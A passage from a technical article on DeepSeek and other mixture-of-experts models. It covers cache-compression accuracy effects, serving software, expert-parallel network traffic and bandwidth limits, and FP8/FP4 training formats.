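DeepSeek's own results show little sign of a loss from compression. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the base model of V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. The effect of compression can't be isolated from these scores because the models also differ in training data and size. V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, well below V4-Pro, although it matched or beat V4-Pro on several tests of knowledge and code. Its stronger compression may explain the lower LongBench-V2 score, but so may its size, since it has only a third of V4-Pro's parameters.

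At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on MRCR, which tests retrieval from long conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3. V4's accuracy was stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly beyond that. DeepSeek didn't train a version of V4 with full attention, so nobody can tell how much of the decline full attention would have avoided.

The best evidence that compression reduces accuracy comes from ByteDance, a competitor of DeepSeek. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek's models prompts of 128,000 tokens containing about 16,000 pairs of keys and values (here, words to look up and their answers), and asked for the value of a key near the middle. They sorted the results by where the key fell relative to the boundaries of the compression blocks. In the V4 base models, accuracy differed by up to 40.2 percentage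 points between the best and worst positions. Further training narrowed the gap, and V4.1-Flash had the smallest, though its accuracy still alternated between even and odd positions.

The effect can change a model's answer in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues had the base model of V4-Flash complete a line of DeepSeek's own code, where the correct continuation was "8". They then lengthened a decorative comment above the code, one character at a time. The model's answer switched between "8" and "32" every two tokens, so the pattern repeated every four tokens, which is also how often V4 starts a new merged entry.

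To confirm the cause, they trained a family of small models from scratch that differed mainly in whether and how they compressed the cache. Every compressed model showed the periodic pattern, with gaps of up to 78 points between positions. In models with full attention, the gap never exceeded 6.1 points. One compressed model nearly matched its full-attention counterpart in average accuracy and validation error, but at its worst position it answered 9.9% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% for the counterpart.

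This result weakens any claim that stable average scores show compression does no harm. It doesn't show that V4 is unreliable in general, since looking up one of thousands of near-identical pairs is an unusually hard task. But a developer who tests a compressed model should shift the input text by a few tokens and check whether the answers change.

### What irregular caches demand of serving software

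Serving programs usually use PagedAttention, which divides the cache into blocks that hold a fixed number of tokens and assumes that all layers use the same layout. This lets the software allocate memory in equal pieces and share blocks between requests that begin with the same text. V4 breaks these assumptions because its layers store entries at different rates and in different sizes, the window discards old tokens while the compressed entries remain, and tokens that don't yet fill a block stay in a buffer until the layer can merge them.

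The vLLM team restored some regularity by making every block cover 256 tokens of text, so a block holds 64 entries in a sparse layer and 2 in a heavily compressed one. They treated the waiting tokens as another sliding window so that existing code could manage them. They chose the remaining sizes so that five kinds of cached data fit into three sizes of memory page.

SGLang keeps three pools of cache entries and two pools of half-finished compression data, and all five have to stay consistent. Multi-token prediction makes this harder because the software writes guessed tokens into the buffers before the main model has checked them. After a rejection, new guesses could overwrite data still in use. LMSYS prevented this by doubling the size of the buffers.

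As a result, V4's decode speed in SGLang on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs fell only from 199 to 180 tokens per second as the context grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens.

The layers' uneven cache sizes can even help. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) calculates that for 32 conversations of 64,000 tokens each, V4-Flash's sparse layers hold 14.1 GB of cache, while the windows and heavily compressed layers hold only 0.5 GB. Each decoding step uses a small fraction of the sparse layers' entries, so a system can keep the rest in the host computer's cheaper memory. LMSYS reports that this gives up to three times the throughput on long texts.

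Reusing old conversations was the hardest problem. Providers save caches to disk to avoid processing the same prompt twice, but the uncompressed windows took up nearly half of that storage for V4. If the windows are not saved, the system has to rebuild them. Each layer's window depends on the one in the layer below, so an exact rebuild requires recomputing 128 tokens for every layer, or about 7,800 tokens for V4-Pro. This took too much computation in production. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps the windows in the host's memory for a few minutes instead of saving them to disk. If one is missing, the system recomputes only the last 128 tokens, which gives an approximate result. DeepSeek says the effect on answers is negligible but gives no measurements.

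## Fitting expert layers to the network

Compressing the cache does not shrink the weights, the other large item in memory. In DeepSeek-V3, about 97% of the weights belong to the experts, with 256 experts in each of 58 layers. The experts fill the memory of many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at each of these layers.

### What a mixture of experts costs

Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 GFLOP (billion floating-point operations) per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model in which every token uses every weight, takes 2,448 GFLOP per token. V3 therefore requires about a tenth of the arithmetic, but it has 671 billion weights to store, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

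A mixture-of-experts model also creates network traffic that a dense model doesn't. Each GPU holds a few of a layer's experts. In the dispatch step, a GPU sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for that token. In the combine step, those GPUs return the experts' outputs. V3's vectors have 7,168 numbers, which DeepSeek sends in 8 bits each and returns in 16 to preserve accuracy, so a round trip to one expert moves about 21.5 kB. With eight chosen experts in each of 58 layers, a single forward pass can move 10 MB for one token.

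In V3, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time if nobody optimizes it, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The arithmetic is also less efficient, because small experts produce many small matrix multiplications. Matrix multiplications take up less than half of the running time in V3, compared with about 70% in Llama 3 405B. Much of V3's remaining time goes to operations such as sorting tokens by expert.

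GPUs also have to wait for those that hold popular experts. To correct this, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not how much each one contributes to the result. For inference, DeepSeek also places extra copies of the busiest experts on other GPUs. Its smallest decode system for V3 had 320 GPUs, 64 of which held these copies and the shared expert, which every token uses.

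### Four servers per token

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 whose NVLink bandwidth NVIDIA had cut from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with regulations. Each server has eight GPUs. Within a server, NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction per GPU, or about 160 in practice. Between servers, each GPU has a 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand link, which gives 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice. NVLink is therefore about four times as fast as InfiniBand here.

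DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over eight servers, in groups of 32. If sending one token between servers takes time *t*, sending it to eight experts on eight different servers takes 8*t*. When several of the experts share a server, the sender can transmit a single copy, which the receiving GPU forwards over NVLink. On the way back, the server adds up its experts' outputs and returns one vector. Sending a token to *M* servers then takes *Mt*, however many experts it uses on each. As *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains, traffic depends mainly on how many devices a token visits, not on how many experts it uses.

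DeepSeek then changed the model so that *M* never exceeds four. For each server, the router adds the two highest expert scores. It keeps the four servers with the highest sums and chooses the eight experts only from those servers.

If the router chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread across an average of about 5.3 of the eight servers. Forwarding alone would then save about a third of the traffic between servers, and the four-server limit would remove about a quarter of what remained. Forwarding leaves the model's output unchanged, but the limit can exclude an expert the router would otherwise choose. Zhao and colleagues say they tested the limit's effect on accuracy, but the figure they give, a loss of less than 0.25%, is for 8-bit training.

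Limiting each token to at most four servers cuts its traffic from 10 MB to 5 MB, which takes 100 microseconds to send at 50 GB/s. The forward pass needs about 74 GFLOP per token, which takes 93 microseconds on a GPU that sustains 40% of its 8-bit peak. This rough estimate agrees with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which gives a computation-to-communication ratio of about 1:1. If computation and communication did not overlap, the GPUs would be idle about half the time.

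DeepSeek hid the communication with a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one group of tokens with the backward pass of another, so one group's vectors travel while the GPU computes on the other. NVIDIA used a similar schedule on H100s to reduce the exchange's share of V3's training time from 30–40% to less than 5%.

The overlap takes processor units away from computation. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that run its programs, and DeepSeek used 20 of them to forward, add and convert data in transit. NVIDIA found that giving up 20 units made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. For decode, DeepSeek has the network cards transfer the data directly, which leaves all the units free for computation.

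The design also left some NVLink capacity unused. NVLink delivers 160 GB/s and InfiniBand 50 GB/s, so each server can forward a token to 3.2 experts in the time it takes one copy to arrive. V3 could therefore have used 13 experts per token instead of eight without increasing communication time.

### How fast the network lets a model answer

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the fastest speed at which V3 could generate text if the network were the only constraint. They assumed that each device holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time, and that each token goes to its eight chosen experts and the shared one. Dispatch and combine together then take

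(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 120.96 µs.

To keep the GPUs busy, the system alternates between two batches, computing on one while the other is on the network. If computation takes almost no time, a layer lasts as long as the two batches' exchanges, or 241.92 µs. For V3's 61 layers, this gives

61 × 241.92 µs = 14.76 ms per token,

or about 67 tokens per second for each user. On a GB200 rack, where NVLink carries 900 GB/s in each direction, the exchange takes 6.72 µs. The limit becomes 0.82 ms per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

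Zhao and colleagues describe the GB200 figure as purely theoretical and did not test it. They note that real systems don't use their full bandwidth, and that attention usually takes most of the time when conversations are long. (V3's first three layers have no routed experts, but leaving them out changes the result by only 5%.)

The formula counts only bytes and ignores fixed delays, which makes the GB200 figure especially optimistic. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the exchange for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a GB200 rack with one token per GPU in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026). Transferring the data alone would take less than a microsecond, but the exchange took about 17 µs even with their fastest method. Using 17 µs in place of 6.72 µs raises the minimum time per token to 2.1 ms, which limits speed to about 480 tokens per second.

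Measured speeds are lower still. NVIDIA cites benchmarks in which V4-Pro generates over 150 tokens per second per user on a GB200 rack. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek's own software reaches about 250 with the smaller V4.1-Flash by drafting several tokens per step. Neither model is V3, so these figures are only a rough check on the limit.

### Why DeepSeek-V4 could drop the limit

For V4, DeepSeek removed the limit on how many servers each token's experts could be on and reorganized how it splits the training work among GPUs. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't explain why the limit was removed, but it would have saved less than in V3 because V4 uses six routed experts per token instead of eight. If the router chose the six at random from eight servers, they would be on about 4.4 servers on average, and a limit of four would cut the traffic by about 12%.

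Newer hardware also makes the limit less useful. In NVIDIA's measurements, spreading the experts over 64 GPUs instead of eight increased dispatch time on H100s from 0.66 to 4.6 ms, because most of the traffic then had to leave the server. On GB200s, where all 64 GPUs share NVLink, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.68 ms.

V4's software also overlaps more of the communication with computation. After dispatch, an expert layer performs two rounds of matrix multiplication and then the combine step. An earlier system, Comet, overlapped dispatch with the first round and combine with the second. DeepSeek instead divides the experts into small groups called waves. The GPU starts computing on a wave as soon as all its tokens have arrived, while the tokens for the next wave are in transit and the results of finished experts are being sent back. A single kernel, MegaMoE, runs the whole process.

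DeepSeek reports that this fusion makes general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software without it, and up to 1.96 times as fast in work where delay matters most, such as serving AI agents at high speed. As in the roofline method, overlap alone can at most double the speed, and only when communication and computation take equally long.

Li and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and have built a competing design, ran MegaMoE on eight B300 GPUs. For V4.1-Flash, it was 1.25 to 1.68 times as fast as the unfused software that is DeepSeek's baseline in MegaMoE's test. The results largely support DeepSeek's claim, although the gain was smallest at 128 tokens per GPU, a plausible batch size for decode.

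### How much bandwidth is enough

Communication stays hidden as long as it takes no longer than computation. For a chip with peak speed *C* and link bandwidth *B*, this requires

*C*/*B* ≤ FLOP computed / bytes sent.

Let *h* be the width of a token's vector and *d* the width of the intermediate vector inside an expert. An expert in V4 has three matrices of *h* × *d* weights, so at 2 FLOP per weight, processing one token takes 6*hd* FLOP. Sending the token in 8 bits and returning the result in 16 takes 3*h* bytes. The condition becomes

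*C*/*B* ≤ 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d*.

In V4-Pro, *d* is 3,072, which gives 6,144 FLOP per byte. Each GB/s of bandwidth can therefore hide the communication for 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing speed. The number of tokens and the width of the vector cancel out, so the ratio depends only on the width of the experts. Wider experts do more arithmetic on each vector they receive.

The table applies the condition to several models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It uses peak 8-bit speeds of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 5,000 TFLOP/s for the GB200. The GB200 figure is twice the chip's 16-bit speed. NVLink provides 450 GB/s in each direction on the H100 and 900 GB/s on the GB200.

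| Model | Expert width *d* | Highest *C*/*B*, in FLOP per byte | Bandwidth needed on H100 | Bandwidth needed on GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, V4-Flash | 2,048 | 4,096 | 483 GB/s | 1,221 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2,304 | 4,608 | 429 GB/s | 1,085 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 322 GB/s | 814 GB/s |

V4-Pro and Kimi K3 meet the condition on both the H100 and the GB200. V3 and V4-Flash narrowly miss it on the H100, but would meet it if the chip ran at 80% of its peak, as real chips often do. Even at 80% of peak, they would fall slightly short on the GB200.

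The threshold depends on the model as much as on the chip, and models change quickly. In September 2026, DeepSeek began phasing out V4-Pro and redirecting its requests to V4.1-Flash, whose narrower experts need a third more bandwidth for the same computing speed. A chip designed to match V4-Pro exactly would already have too little bandwidth for V4.1-Flash.

Above the threshold, extra bandwidth only shortens transfers that already finish while the computation runs. DeepSeek therefore advises chip makers to aim for the balance point instead of increasing bandwidth without limit.

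In *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by modelling V3 on 64 H100s with different link speeds. When texts were short, computation overlapped with communication, and users could wait more than 60 ms per token, 150 GB/s links gave nearly the same throughput as 450 GB/s links. At 50 GB/s, communication took too long for computation to hide it. Across their scenarios, using the most cost-effective bandwidth instead of the H100's raised throughput per unit of cost by 6–27%.

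Choi and colleagues' 150 GB/s is far below the 483 GB/s in the table for V3. They overlapped communication with attention as well as with the experts' arithmetic, and used measured computing speeds instead of peak ones. The condition derived from 2*d* is therefore stricter than necessary when other work can fill the waiting time. The savings are less certain than the speeds, because they estimated network costs from retail prices. Their predicted running times were within 10% of measurements on existing H100 systems, but they calculated the output with slower links instead of measuring it.

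### When the condition fails

Between racks, a Blackwell GPU has only 100 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction. This makes *C*/*B* for a GB200 50,000 FLOP per byte, about eight times V4-Pro's threshold. Sending a single copy to several experts reduces the traffic, but not nearly enough if most tokens have to leave the rack.

Faster arithmetic can also break the condition. Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is 35,000 TFLOP/s. Its NVLink carries 1,500 GB/s in each direction by NVIDIA's current figures, or 1,800 GB/s by the launch figures, so *C*/*B* is at least 19,000. If a model with V4-Pro's experts did all the expert arithmetic in 4 bits, sent tokens in 4 bits and returned results in 16 bits, its threshold would be about 7,400. At peak speed, the links would then be too slow by a factor of at least 2.6. V4 avoids this for now because it stores its expert weights in 4 bits but multiplies them at 8-bit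 speed. Choi and colleagues expect computing speed and memory bandwidth to improve faster than links in the Rubin generation, which could remove the advantage of cheaper networks.

With small batches, the condition no longer describes what limits the system, because the GPU spends most of its computing time reading expert weights and fixed delays account for most of the exchange time. Splitting a small batch in half to overlap computing with communication may slow the system down, since the GPU has to read most of the weights again for the second half. Choi and colleagues found that the added computing time can exceed the communication time that the overlap saves.

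Li and colleagues found that MegaMoE has a similar weakness. It exchanges lists of tokens before it fetches their vectors, which adds a delay to every layer. Their design skips that step by writing vectors into memory reserved for each sender, but its separate kernels can't overlap the transfers with the experts' arithmetic. On eight GPUs with at most 128 tokens each, their design took up to 30% less time than MegaMoE. From 256 tokens per GPU upwards, MegaMoE was faster, by up to 35% at 4,096. On 64 GPUs, MegaMoE was already faster at 32 tokens per GPU.

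DeepSeek decodes V4.1-Flash with 256 tokens per GPU, four for each of 64 users. At that batch size on eight GPUs, the two designs differed by only about 6%, so hiding communication matters much less in decoding than in prefill or training.

Uneven routing is a problem even with large batches, because the condition assumes that every GPU has the same amount of work. When Li and colleagues simulated routing that strongly favored popular experts at 1,024 tokens per GPU, the busiest GPU had up to 1.9 times its fair share of the work. The layer took 50–70% longer in all three systems they tested. Faster links would not have helped much, because the delay came mainly from computation.

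Power can become a limit even when the overlap works as intended. MegaMoE keeps the arithmetic units, memory and links busy at the same time, and DeepSeek found that the GPU may then slow down to stay within its power budget.

### Changing the model to hide the exchange

Decode produces only one token per conversation at each step, which often leaves too little work for two batches. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead. Normally, a layer's attention can't start until the previous layer's expert results have returned, and the router can't choose the next experts until attention has finished. In the paper's design, BRAID-MoE, attention and the router both work from the token's vector as it was before those results arrived. The system can then return one layer's results and dispatch the tokens for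 the next while attention runs. The experts still receive a vector that includes the returned results, but not the current layer's attention output.

Zarka and colleagues converted an existing 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and tested it on one or two servers with four H100s each. Prefill ran up to 1.29 times as fast as before, and decode up to 1.37 times. When they trained models from scratch, the new design increased validation error by 1% at 0.4 billion parameters and by 0.5% at 2.5 billion. The smaller increase in the larger model is encouraging, but V4-Pro is 640 times larger than that, and two small models are too few to predict the effect at V4-Pro's size.

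Kimi K3 reduces the amount of data instead. Zarka and colleagues describe how it compresses each vector from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers before dispatch and expands the combined result afterwards. This halves both the communication and the experts' arithmetic, but because *h* cancels out of the balance condition, the communication is no easier to hide behind the arithmetic. Moonshot AI used the saving to send each token to 16 of 896 experts. If experts share no copies, K3 therefore sends as many numbers per token in each layer as V3, but to twice as many experts.

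## Choosing number formats and optimizers that suit the chip

Developers can reduce the amount of data sent by sending fewer numbers, as Kimi K3 does, and by using fewer bits for each number. Using fewer bits also saves memory and can speed up the arithmetic.

### How a format divides its bits

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent gives a power of two, so more exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format covers. The fraction locates the number between that power of two and the next, so more fraction bits increase precision. Names such as E4M3 give the number of exponent bits (four) and fraction bits (three), and one more bit holds the sign.

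| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Steps from one power of two to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 8.4 million |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Halving the number of bits per value halves the bytes that memory must hold and links must carry. It can also double the speed of multiplication, because a multiplier's circuit grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length and the same wires deliver twice as many numbers. This speedup requires a chip with arithmetic units built for the format. On the GB200, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), 6-bit formats run no faster than 8-bit ones, so moving a model from eight bits to six saves memory but no arithmetic time.

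### One block by hand

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To store other numbers, software divides them by a scale, rounds the results to the nearest FP4 values and keeps the scale for converting back. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single large entry causes most of the small ones to round to zero. Block scaling limits this error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale.

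Two such formats are in use, the open standard MXFP4 and NVIDIA's NVFP4. In MXFP4, every 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, every 16 numbers share a scale in E4M3, which has finer steps than powers of two, and the whole matrix has one additional 32-bit scale. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

A matrix whose largest entry is 9 might contain a block of four numbers, 0.10, −0.23, 0.31 and 0.42. A single scale for the matrix has to map 9 to 6, so it is 1.5. Dividing 0.31 by 1.5 gives 0.21, which rounds to zero. A scale for this block alone only has to map 0.42 to 6, so the ideal scale is 0.07, and the nearest E4M3 number is 0.0703. Dividing 0.31 by 0.0703 gives 4.41, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.281. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to the next power of two, 0.125, so 0.31 converts back to 0.25.

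| Original | One scale for the matrix (1.5) | Power-of-two block scale (0.125) | E4M3 block scale (0.0703) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| −0.23 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.211 |
| 0.31 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
| 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.422 |

With the E4M3 scale every error is below 10%, while the power-of-two scale has errors of up to 25%. In the MXFP4 column, 0.42 becomes 3 before conversion, so the block never uses the values 4 and 6. Rounding the scale down to 0.0625 would make the steps finer, but 0.42 would then exceed the largest value, and the software would have to clip it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) rounds the scale up for activations and gradients because that did better in preliminary trials.

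### FP8 training in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 was the first open-source large model to use FP8 for training, according to Zhao and colleagues. It ran all the matrix multiplications of its linear layers in FP8, in both the forward and backward passes. Attention, normalization, the expert router and the input and output layers stayed in 16 or 32 bits.

DeepSeek gave each token's activation vector one scale for every 128 numbers (a 1×128 tile) and the weights one scale for every 128×128 block. An unusually large activation could therefore reduce the precision of only the 127 others in its tile. When DeepSeek scaled activations in square blocks like the weights, training became unstable. Earlier FP8 methods used E5M2 for gradients because gradients needed its wider range. Small groups need less range, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 everywhere.

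The H800 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, whose matrix units did not support this scheme. They could apply only one scale to a whole matrix, and they added up FP8 products with too little precision. Each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum of thousands of products, and Hopper kept only about 14 bits of the running total and cut off the rest. After 4,096 products of similar size and the same sign, a new product is about 1/4,096 of the total, so only about its top two bits affect the total. For sums of that length in random matrices, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a maximum relative error of nearly 2%.

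DeepSeek's workaround was to interrupt the sum after every 128 products. The matrix units sent the partial sum to the GPU's general-purpose cores, which multiplied it by the scales for those products and added it to a 32-bit total. Because each scaling block also covered 128 products, a single transfer allowed both the scaling and the 32-bit addition. While one group of threads moved its partial sums, another kept the matrix units busy.

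DeepSeek compared this method with BF16 on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, using about 1 trillion training tokens. The relative difference in loss, the error that training minimizes, stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs. A full-size comparison would have cost too much, so the evidence for V3 itself is extrapolated from the smaller models. FP8 at best doubles the speed of matrix multiplication, which takes up less than half of V3's running time, so it could make a whole training step at most about 1.5 times as fast.

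*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's success as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough, arguing that DeepSeek would not otherwise have needed to write its own kernels. It also warns that new methods may suit only the models and settings on which their developers tuned them.

Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers for matrix units that apply block scales themselves and accumulate with more precision. The matrix units in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation do both, reading a scale for each block of 16 or 32 numbers and adding up the results in 32 bits. NVIDIA had announced its block formats before V3 appeared, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* already mentions them, so Blackwell was not a response to DeepSeek's request. Both companies could draw on research into block scaling published in 2023.

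### FP4 weights in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 stores its expert weights in MXFP4, but DeepSeek introduced the format only after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an optimizer that keeps 32-bit weights, which the software rounds to FP4 and then converts to FP8 for multiplication. The backward pass skips the rounding and adjusts the 32-bit weights directly, so the model learns to work with rounded weights.

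The conversion from FP4 to FP8 loses no information as long as the scales within a 128×128 block don't differ too much. An MXFP4 scale is a power of two, so multiplying by it changes only a number's exponent, and the FP8 format E4M3 has two more exponent bits than FP4 to represent the change. DeepSeek checked that V4's weights meet the condition on scales, so it could reuse its FP8 training software without modification.

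Storing V4-Pro's routed experts in MXFP4 instead of FP8 shrinks their roughly 1.55 trillion weights from 1.55 TB to 0.82 TB, scales included. This nearly halves the memory traffic for expert weights in decode, where reading weights often limits the speed. It doesn't speed up the experts' arithmetic, because current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could make the mixed multiplication a third more efficient.

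A model that also does its arithmetic in FP4 gains more. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Super model serves 2.43 times as many tokens in NVFP4 as in BF16. Across 36 benchmarks, the NVFP4 version retains a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy.

### Pre-training in FP4

Pre-training in FP4 is harder because gradients are sensitive to rounding and errors can build up over trillions of tokens. NVIDIA's method has four safeguards:

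- About 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, stays in higher precision.
- Gradients use stochastic rounding. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 in 80% of cases and 3 in 20%, so the average is right and small gradients don't all become zero.
- Weights share a scale in 16×16 blocks. The backward pass reads the matrix by columns, and with separate scales for row segments it would see different rounded weights from the forward pass.
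- A Hadamard transform spreads large values over their neighbours before rounding. It multiplies both matrices by an orthogonal matrix *H*, which cancels out of the product because (*HA*)ᵀ(*HB*) = *A*ᵀ*B*. The simplest version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which needs far less range.

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The loss gap was below 1% for most of the run and slightly above 1.5% at the end. Scores on MMLU-Pro were almost equal, at 62.58% for this model and 62.62% for the FP8 version, but its average on coding tests was lower, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%. Removing any of the safeguards made training worse.

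*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest FP4 experiment that NVIDIA knew of in June 2026, in which the company pre-trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, NVIDIA copied the model, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies' on average. The copies started from weights trained in FP4, so the gap might have been larger against a model trained in BF16 from the start.

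Training diverged twice, with the loss rising instead of falling. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a change engineers had made to save network traffic. They had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, and BF16's seven fraction bits lost the small contributions from the multi-token prediction modules. Returning to FP32 fixed the problem. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, which suggests that FP4 arithmetic was not the immediate cause, though earlier FP4 training could still have contributed. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate early and cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

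The gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of less than 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and less than 0.6% for one with 8 billion. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. The gaps were under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and under 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Higher precision is still necessary in places, though. When they put every layer of the dense model in FP4, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens. They found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better early on. A short trial can therefore catch a serious instability but can't show which method is best.

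AMD's results are less advanced. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 in BF16. Their main addition targets weights that flip between two neighbouring FP4 values while the underlying 32-bit value hardly moves. Every 200 steps, the software finds weights whose rounded value has moved more than four times as far as the 32-bit value, and sets the 32-bit value to the rounded one. This reduced the extra steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. The 5% is imprecise because they measured validation loss only every 768 steps, or about 5% of the run. They simulated FP4 on older chips, so the experiment does not measure FP4's speed.

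### What FP4 training gains

Hu measured both speed and loss for an 8-billion-parameter model on GB200s. FP4 multiplication has four times the peak speed of BF16 on this chip, but the best method only doubled training speed. Before each multiplication, the GPU has to find the largest value in each block, compute scales, round the numbers and arrange them in separate layouts for the forward and backward passes. If separate kernels do this, they move 16-bit data through memory, which can cancel the entire speedup. With NVFP4, the GPU also has to find the largest value in the entire matrix before it can finish any block, while with MXFP4 it can finish each block independently.

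Kaplan and colleagues found that loss scales roughly as training compute to the power of −0.05, so making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 22% more compute. The last column divides each speedup by the factor by which compute must increase to make up for the higher loss.

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup | Loss above BF16 | Speedup after making up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
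| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.21 |
| NVFP4 throughout | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.12 |
| MXFP4, with fused kernels | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.30 |

By this rough estimate, FP4 saves much less than you would expect from the raw speeds. But at a loss gap of 0.4%, like that of Nemotron 3 Ultra, making up the difference would take only about 8% more training. The estimate may also understate the savings, because a small difference in loss doesn't always affect what a model can do. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tested a switch to 8-bit training near the end of a run. The loss improved, but scores on other tasks did not.

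The safeguards take time as well. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model ran 21% faster on a GB200 after the Hadamard transform was removed and its last 16 BF16 layers were switched to FP4. The paper proposes making these safeguards unnecessary by using the spare sign bit in each block's scale as a fifth exponent bit. Blackwell's FP4 units don't accept such scales, so using the format at full speed would require a change to the chip.

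### An accurate format that DeepSeek dropped

DeepSeek also designed a format of its own, LogFMT, to compress the vectors that experts send back. For each tile of 128 numbers, it takes the logarithms of their absolute values, finds the smallest and largest, and divides the interval between them into equal steps. With *n* bits, one of them for the sign, the step is

(max − min) / (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2).

Eight bits therefore give 126 steps, fitted to the numbers in that tile. In simulations on models with about 7 billion parameters, 8-bit LogFMT was more accurate than either FP8 format, and a 10-bit version was about as good as BF16.

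DeepSeek did not adopt LogFMT. Hopper's matrix units can't compute with it, so the GPU would have to convert every number on arrival, and it can't calculate logarithms and exponentials fast enough. Zhao and colleagues put the overhead at 50–100% if the conversion is part of the exchange between GPUs. Using 10-bit numbers for the return trip would save only 25%, cutting the round trip from three bytes per number to 2.25. If the overhead applies to the whole exchange, LogFMT would have made the exchange 12–50% longer.

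### Recomputation and sharding

Changes to the training algorithm can also save memory. In the scheme that Gholami and colleagues describe, discarding activations and recomputing them later cuts memory use by up to a factor of five and adds 20% more arithmetic. The amount of extra arithmetic depends on which activations the system discards. In the earlier example of a 4,096-token text at width 8,192, attention's intermediate results take up 5.4 of the 6.5 GB per layer. At that length, attention needs only a sixteenth as much arithmetic as the weights, and recomputation repeats just the forward third of it. Discarding these results therefore adds about 2% to the arithmetic, though moving the data again also takes time.

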